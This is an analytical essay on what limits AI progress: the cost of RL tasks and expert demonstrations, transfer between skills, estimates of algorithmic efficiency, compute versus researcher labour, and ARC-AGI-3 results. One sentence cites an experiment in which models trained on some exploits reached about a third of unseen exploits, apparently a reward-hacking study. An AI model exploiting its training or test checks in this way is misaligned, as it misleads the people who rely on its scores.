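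*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that each attempt at a task will soon take 500,000 tokens and values them at $15 per million, the price customers paid for xAI's Grok 4. With 64 attempts, the compute for one training run costs 0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs.

They concluded that saving money on tasks is a false economy. With $2,400 of compute, the total cost is $2,500 for a $100 task and $4,400 for a $2,000 task. The expensive task is the better purchase if the model learns more than 1.76 times as much from it. The three work at Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion also depends on valuing compute at the price customers pay. Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving. At a similar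 margin, the $2,400 of compute would cost the developer only about $360, and the case for buying the $2,000 task would be much weaker. Customer prices are still the right measure for a company that has more demand than chips, as Anthropic says it does, because it could have sold every token it uses for training.

### A budget for financial modelling

These prices give a rough estimate of what it would cost to teach an AI model one occupation. Suppose 100 bankers each build 50 financial models in a year, spending ten hours on each, and the developer also buys one RL task per financial model. These quantities are guesses, because El Chmouri doesn't say how long each financial model takes and nobody has published how many tasks an occupation requires.

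| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5,000 × 10 hours × $150 | $7.5 million |
| Copy of a spreadsheet program | 1 × $300,000 | $0.3 million |
| RL tasks | 5,000 × $2,000 | $10 million |
| Compute for RL | 5,000 × $2,400 | $12 million |
| Total | | $29.8 million |

Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the whole budget equals about 14 hours of that spending. If each model took 40 hours, the demonstrations would cost $30 million, and the total would still be little more than one day's spending. A supplier's margin would add several million dollars, and exclusive rights would add a further cost.

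One occupation is therefore easy to afford, but a thousand would cost $17.8 billion for data alone, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026. A thousand occupations would also need five million tasks, each with a tested scorer.

The shortage of good training tasks slows progress rather than capping it, but money may not relieve it quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. A researcher said it was hard to motivate contractors and to make sure they didn't simply hand the work to a language model. A founder said that the only limit on his company's revenue was how fast it could produce tasks that were good enough.

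### How far training on one task helps with others

The $17.8 billion estimate for a thousand occupations assumes no transfer, meaning that nothing a model learns in one job helps with another. If training for one occupation also covered nine others, the data would cost $1.8 billion. There is little direct public evidence on transfer, and much of the rest is opinion or inference.

Developers' purchases are weak evidence that transfer is limited. Developers trained models on mathematics and code first, and they would have little reason to buy copies of Salesforce and Excel for training if those skills had carried over fully to office work. But even a model that transfers well would benefit from practising the actual job, and that practice costs little compared with compute. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities, and another person thought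 demand for those tasks might be shrinking. Forethought also judges that what models learn from RL still generalises poorly.

Many researchers expect better transfer from programming to AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI systems first helping with programming and gradually becoming autonomous researchers. One thought that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". These are predictions, but programming and AI research do share tools and much of their daily work. EleutherAI's experiment measured transfer between closely related tasks, and models trained on some exploits could reach about a third of the exploits they had not seen.

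Poor training tasks could also explain poor transfer. On this view, developers have increased RL compute faster than they could find decent environments, and performance will jump once they have good ones. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* discusses this argument skeptically. Barber and Denain's interviews support its premise, since one researcher complained of many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites. The interviews don't establish that better environments would produce a jump, and suppliers have an interest in claiming that they would.

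How much a developer needs skills to transfer between fields depends on its aim. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. If programming skill carries over to AI research but not to law or banking, AI could still speed up its own development, but developers would need separate data for each of the other professions.

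### Whether AI could end the shortage

A developer might not have to buy millions of tasks if AI systems first improved the way they learn. Forethought makes this argument about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors and progress accelerates with roughly the same number of chips. It expects data shortages to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating.

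One objection is that today's methods would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought agrees about today's methods, but expects that AI systems will by then have invented a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience, which would be plenty for such a method.

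Forethought argues that a method invented on virtual tasks would work on real ones, because training methods generalise well, unlike the models they produce. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but one method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered each game. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, also works for images and sound, although researchers developed it for text. Companies might refuse to hand over records that give them a competitive edge, but Forethought thinks developers could pay them enough or build each company a private model. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion.

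Another objection is that past progress relied on exponential growth in data. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress gets more out of existing data.

Data quality is harder to keep improving, because better data currently comes from people. Developers filter out bad text or pay bankers to show how they work. Once AI surpasses the best bankers, no person can demonstrate anything better. Forethought replies that difficult tasks are easier to set and check than to solve, so people and AI systems can still build tasks that challenge a superhuman model. An AI system could also think for a long time about one problem and use the result as a demonstration, but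 this uses scarce compute, so progress would slow.

The last obstacle Forethought describes is the "paradigm tax". Models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for it. A system that matched human researchers at working with Transformers could then be worse than them at working with the architecture it invented. It could write the missing tutorials itself, but this takes compute, and models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people.

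Forethought expects each of these costs to slow every step of AI progress by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, so progress still accelerates.

That conclusion depends on how much each step slows down. Suppose the steps would have taken four months and three months. If the first takes 50% longer and the second twice as long, both take six months and there is no acceleration. The second step could well slow down more, since a technique built on several unfamiliar inventions may be harder to learn than one built on a single new idea. Forethought considers a case with the opposite effect. If data quality is already getting harder to improve as it nears the human level, the slowdown is part of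 today's trend and would end once AI passes that level.

The most important assumption is that AI will first invent a more efficient learner, and the evidence for it is thin. By Forethought's count, language models learn from between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes. Human learning shows that a more efficient learner is possible, but not that AI systems will find one soon. The best combination of pretraining methods that Kim and colleagues found reduced the data needed by a factor of about five, on a small dataset. Researchers would need seven or eight independent savings of that size to match people. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will become that efficient, because it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved. It also has hopes for models that learn during use, synthetic data and entirely new methods.

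The assumed order of events may also be wrong. A reader suggested in a comment on the article that an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research taste has to keep up with a constantly changing field, and each change leaves only a few results to learn from. Forethought expects AI to compensate with speed, knowledge and numbers, and people to keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. That is plausible at the start, but people could remain a bottleneck.

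Forethought also accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If RL continues to transfer badly, developers may have to record or build tasks for most of what a researcher does. This would be easier for them than recreating a bank's work, because the research happens in their own offices, but they would have to finish before a better learner could make these tasks unnecessary.

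## Algorithmic progress and the researchers and experiments behind it

How soon AI learns more efficiently depends on how quickly researchers, human or artificial, find better methods. The usual figures suggest that each year developers need several times less training compute to reach the same level of capability. But forecasters normally credit algorithms with all the progress that compute doesn't explain, including gains from better data and gains that appear only because training runs keep getting larger.

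### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They compare how much models improved with how much more compute went into them, and attribute any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain to algorithms.

The frontier gains about 14 points a year on the ECI. At 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, that is roughly equivalent to using e^(14/6.5), or 8.6, times as much compute. If the compute in frontier training runs also grew 4.5-fold in a year, in line with its long-run trend, algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 1.9. If compute grew by only 50%, they accounted for a factor of 5.7. Developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer.

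Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to make such estimates. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute used by models that reached it fell. Few models have the same level of capability, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

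The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 200 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any date. Parker Whitfill objected that the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the formula mixes up the effects of the two. He argued that true progress could be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's article, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

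Later estimates are mostly higher. The article collects several from 2025 (by Scher; Whitfill, Snodin and Becker; and Ho and colleagues again) and adds its own best guess.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) |
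| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The best guess covers all of training, including RL, for which there is very little public data. It is hard to reconcile with the ECI, because a tenfold gain in efficiency would by itself exceed the 8.6-fold total from compute and algorithms together. Either training compute has barely grown lately, the guess is too high, or the conversion from compute to ECI points is inaccurate. Slow growth in compute is a possible explanation, since Epoch AI thinks capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

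A direct comparison of two models gives a lower estimate, a two- to fivefold gain per year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far better on the MMLU exam.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute or cost needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one, which has fallen largely because developers train small models to imitate large ones. Because the estimates measure three different quantities, their similar rates don't confirm one another.

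### Gains that appear only at scale

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and the two have broadly similar designs. Yet if methods became ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the sources of algorithmic progress. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Replacing most components increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The full modern design was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers used before the Transformer, although multiplying the individual gains together had predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous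 allowances for improvements they did not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues found.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and the LSTM fell further behind as the training runs grew. Epoch AI estimates from these results that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so thirty times more compute quadrupled the benefit. By contrast, a Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost as well as a modern one.

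Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues split the gain into three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer;
- 3.7-fold from adopting Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text, in place of an earlier rule that used too little text for large models;
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted.

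Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, uncounted inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

A developer can record efficiency gains every year without anyone inventing anything. If a company trains a series of models with the same Transformer design and more compute each time, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A group that never trained with more than about 10¹⁶ operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from algorithms over the whole period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives for hardware in ten years.

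If this is right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. The evidence comes from very small models, though. The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small changes in the slope greatly change the result. When Epoch AI extended a curve from the same project to 10²³ operations, it got a gain of over 20,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller. But researchers have spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which by another estimate are equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute.

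### Better data counted as better algorithms

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead explains this puzzle by differences in training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, and he attributes nearly all of the gap to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that developers measure. He suspects Llama 2 would still do better on material that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

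He admits that this is an impression from working in the field. To test it, he proposes training a 2022 and a 2025 architecture on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since run something close to that experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth 12 times more compute, compared with 3.7 times for moving from the 2019 recipe, GPT-2's, to the 2025 one.

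Changing both the data and the algorithms brought a gain of 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, so the two improvements evidently overlap when expressed as compute, much as the components in Gundlach's experiment did. The combined gain therefore can't be split neatly into a data share and an algorithm share, but the result shows that data alone can produce a large part of what forecasters had been calling algorithmic progress.

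Gundlach's experiments seem to conflict with this because they attribute little of the progress to data, but they compared how well models predict text. A model that trains on exam-style questions may get much better at exams without predicting ordinary web pages any better. Gundlach and colleagues also did not vary the training data. They allowed for at most a threefold gain from data, based on a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the best new dataset in that study was reportedly ten times more efficient.

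More importantly, the benefit of better data may not hold for frontier models. A large model can absorb much more junk data than a small one, which has little capacity to waste, and a developer that filters strictly will have to repeat the remaining data many times. Patel and Han also point out that much research on architectures makes huge training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit their measure doesn't count.

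Some of the apparent progress also comes from how researchers count compute. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the older model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this kind of imitation, called distillation, looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency even though the large model had to be trained first. A developer at the frontier has no larger model to copy. Epoch AI accepts that data and scale both matter but isn't convinced that either fully explains the apparent progress, partly because some of the studies that found rapid progress had tried to exclude distilled models.

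How much money can do depends on where the gain comes from. If most of it comes from scale, a developer can sustain it by buying chips. If it comes from expert-made data, the developer can buy that too, but Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be very slow and expensive, so he lengthened his AI timeline slightly. If it comes from filtering, the gain is limited, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive.

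### How new ideas depend on old ones

Whatever share of the gain does come from new ideas, economists model it with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work on economic growth:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how much it improves in a year, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort produces only 1.4 times the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". The exponent φ (phi) accounts for past discoveries, which can speed up progress by providing better tools or slow it down because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

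Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = θ × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

If φ is below 1, the growth rate of A falls as A rises unless research effort rises too. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found φ well below 1, so those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at a steady rate.

In steady growth, efficiency grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. One pair of values that fits is λ = 1 and φ = 0. If a developer with those values stopped increasing its research effort, its efficiency would grow 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third, because it would add the same absolute improvement each year to a larger base.

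With Epoch AI's tenfold figure for efficiency, the return would be about 2.1. But this calculation attributes the whole gain to researchers. If larger training runs produced much of it, the return to research is lower, and hiring more people or running more AI systems as researchers would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

### Buying researchers and experiments

Developers have increased research effort mainly by spending more. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though not all of those people do research. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have about 1.2 million after five years. Higher pay is an effective way for one company to get researchers, but across the industry it mostly moves the same people around, because graduates drawn to the field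 by today's salaries will need years of training.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar.

Experiments may need so much compute because some gains depend on scale. An invention that helps only in large training runs looks unimpressive in a small test. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. The reverse also happens. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

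Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ) in the formula from the first section. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

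The method relies on prices. If a company minimises its costs, then:

ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses σ% more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labour could replace compute fairly easily. Their second estimate, which measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

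The two versions disagree because the price of an operation and the price of a frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. If operations become ten times cheaper but a frontier model needs a hundred times as many, an experiment at that scale costs ten times more. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This means they were using compute in place of people if it was getting cheaper, but that they could not do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

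The data are not enough to determine which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, the same year for which the other estimate puts experiments at nine times the final runs. The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. It stayed well above 1 in most checks, but another way of calculating that price reduced it to 0.89, which would indicate complements rather than substitutes.

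A worked example shows how much depends on σ. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour is a third of research costs and experiments are the rest, multiplying labour by 4 or by 100 raises research effort by these amounts:

| σ | Effort with 4 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.8× | 20× |
| 1 | 1.6× | 4.6× |
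| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| near 0 | 1× | 1× |

As in the first section's example, whether inputs are substitutes or complements matters more as their mix shifts, and AI researchers might multiply labour a hundredfold. The second estimate of σ fits better with what Gundlach and Paino report about scale. But if researchers learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones more reliably, each experiment will need less compute, and the compute shortage will ease without more chips.

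### Why a million researchers may not be enough

Extra researchers may run into another limit even when chips are plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between goods and ideas. Twice the workers and machines can make at least twice as many cars by repeating the same work, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would.

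The usual equation allows for duplicated research through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify changes, make them, test them and then start again with what they have learned. In his model, useful research effort is capped at the amount that current tools and organisation can put to use at once.

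Two things limit that second quantity in AI research. First, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one much shorter. Small-batch training on repeated text had the same problem. Second, a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to investigate next.

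AI systems should coordinate better than people, because copies can share code, logs and everything they know without years of training. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number that can usefully work together, though not without limit. But for now, copies of the same model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

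Progress after the jump depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual model holds. If they lag behind the researchers but improve faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If they improve no faster than technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate only once. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has normally been the tighter limit, so history offers little evidence about which case applies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

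Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, and data in five. One scientist at a frontier company called human time a "massive" constraint that would disappear once models could judge their own answers. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find having ideas harder. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the bottleneck would be picking the good ones, which experienced scientists also find difficult. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. The sample is small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

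### How much research AI already does

AI already does a growing share of the work of implementing ideas. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that AI made its own staff about four times as productive. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

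None of these figures measures research progress. The first two are people's estimates of their own productivity, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. Even if AI had multiplied all research labour by four, the table above implies that total effort would grow by a factor of at most 1.8, and by less if experiments are hard to replace.

Tests of the models themselves give mixed results. On problems such as making code run faster, recent models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that reviewers rated research ideas from AI highly compared with those from people. Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that AI systems were weak in both judgement and execution. These two findings are compatible, because a proposal can look good to a reviewer and still fail when somebody tries it.

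AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1% in a real training programme. The gain was small, but AlphaEvolve was an early system, and a computer could check every attempt it made at the problem.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where checking a result takes few resources, as with the efficiency of running a model, and least where it takes many, as with new architectures. Choosing better training data may also take few resources to check. Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could filter a dataset in many ways, train a model on each version and keep whatever works. If Millidge is right about where past progress came from, AI could speed up the kind of work that produced much of it. An advance like the Transformer would be harder to speed up, because most of its advantage would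 not have shown up in a small experiment. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

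## Whether current methods lack something essential

Some researchers think AI needs at least one more invention as important as the Transformer before it can match people. They claim that more data, more compute and gradual gains in efficiency will not produce certain abilities. Models would keep improving at what they already do, but would stay at roughly the same level on those abilities until somebody found a new method. That would be a ceiling in the sense of the first section, and buying more chips or text would not raise it.

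A milder view is much more common. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe of pretraining and RL is not enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people. They distinguish evolutions of the recipe, such as longer memory or learning during use, from paradigm shifts, such as a new architecture. They think AGI will require some of the evolutions, which many researchers are already working on. Paradigm shifts are much harder to predict.

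The best-known skeptics disagree about how much has to change. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants the largest change. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text never acquires a good model of the physical world, and that AI needs a different architecture to learn one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is more hopeful about gradual work. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI a decade away but called the remaining problems "tractable". A month later Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel that AI was moving "from the age of scaling to the age of research".

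### Unfamiliar situations

Sutskever's reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means coping with situations unlike those in training. The most direct test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. ARC Prize, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026.

In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. According to the paper, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished without having seen them before.

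The score for a level is the number of actions a typical successful person needs divided by the number the model needs, squared. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. At 50 actions it gets 4%, and beyond that the evaluators stop the attempt. Later levels count for more. Every game is solvable by humans, but not everyone can solve every game. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

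When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models, so scores did not improve at first. In July the record went from 7.8%, by GPT-5.6 Sol, to 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores come from the standard setup, which gives every model the same simple interface. The flat scores in the spring did not reflect a ceiling, since newer models far exceeded them within six months.

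ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. The organisation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Astra's standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $18 for each game they completed.

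It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond these games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and has not explained the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles is a plausible cause. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by a much smaller margin. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules unusually. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a weak result on one game could be an isolated lapse. Ning later said that the gains on Witness were broader than he had first suggested, though still far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

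The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could train for such a test without seeing it. A model invents similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests. In one run, Gemini 3 used the numerical colour code of those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. If similar training explains much of the rise in 2026, developers have trained for one more kind of task, as they did with spreadsheets, and may have to do the same for the next unfamiliar kind.

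Performance on professional work has risen much less. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the two tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better on long knowledge-work projects but worse on customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. It also did worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. One model's poor results may have causes specific to that model, so they are weak evidence of a general limit. But they show that a model can get much better at learning new games without improving as much at useful work.

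### Learning from little data

Patel (2026) points out in *The sample efficiency black hole* that sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill, is also one definition of intelligence. A fair test would give a person and a model the same amount of practice in a field new to both. Forethought instead compared their total training and found people far more sample-efficient. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data.

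Within a session, however, Astra with OpenAI's own memory features needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI learned to finish the games.

Those who expect current methods to suffice can therefore argue that inefficient training matters little, because a developer trains a model once and serves it to millions of people, who mainly care how quickly it learns while they use it. The argument holds for a game that a person can finish in a few minutes, but it is weaker for a job that takes months to learn, because the model loses most of what it learned in a session when the session ends.

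### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means acquiring new skills during use and keeping them, without losing old ones. Today's models can't do this by changing their parameters, so a user's correction stays in the conversation where it was made. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, compares this with the brain, where the hippocampus can store something new without overwriting everything else. Language models have no equivalent. Developers also have a reason to keep the parameters fixed, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist.

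Patel regards this as the main obstacle to AI that can do a whole job. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves, and the next starts from written notes about what went wrong. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts and pick clips for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved.

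His test is an AI video editor that understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would after six months on the job. He gave even odds that AI would learn this well in any white-collar job by 2032.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that AI should automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because it is "sufficiently easy to collect data" on all the tasks. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. They disagree about how much of a job consists of tasks that most companies share. A developer can buy demonstrations and RL environments for those tasks, but no supplier can prepare data in advance on one employer, one set of clients and last month's mistakes.

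In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also took developers' purchases of training tasks as evidence that they are not close to a model that learns like a human. If they were, he argued, there would be little future in training models on long lists of tasks with checkable results. The purchases are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a developer that expected a better learner in three years would still want a model that could use Excel this year, and might need that model's help to invent the better learner.

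Others expect models to learn mostly through ordinary memory. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that models will become quite useful learners over 2026 and 2027 by writing notes for themselves, searching long records and summarising conversations that get too long (compaction). This requires no change to the parameters after release, and developers already train models for it.

An OpenAI experiment supports this view. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced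 a sixth as much text. In ARC Prize's tests, similar features raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings as fair if a company offers them to all its customers and did not design them for the test. So a good part of what looked like an inability to learn was a memory problem that engineers fixed with existing tools.

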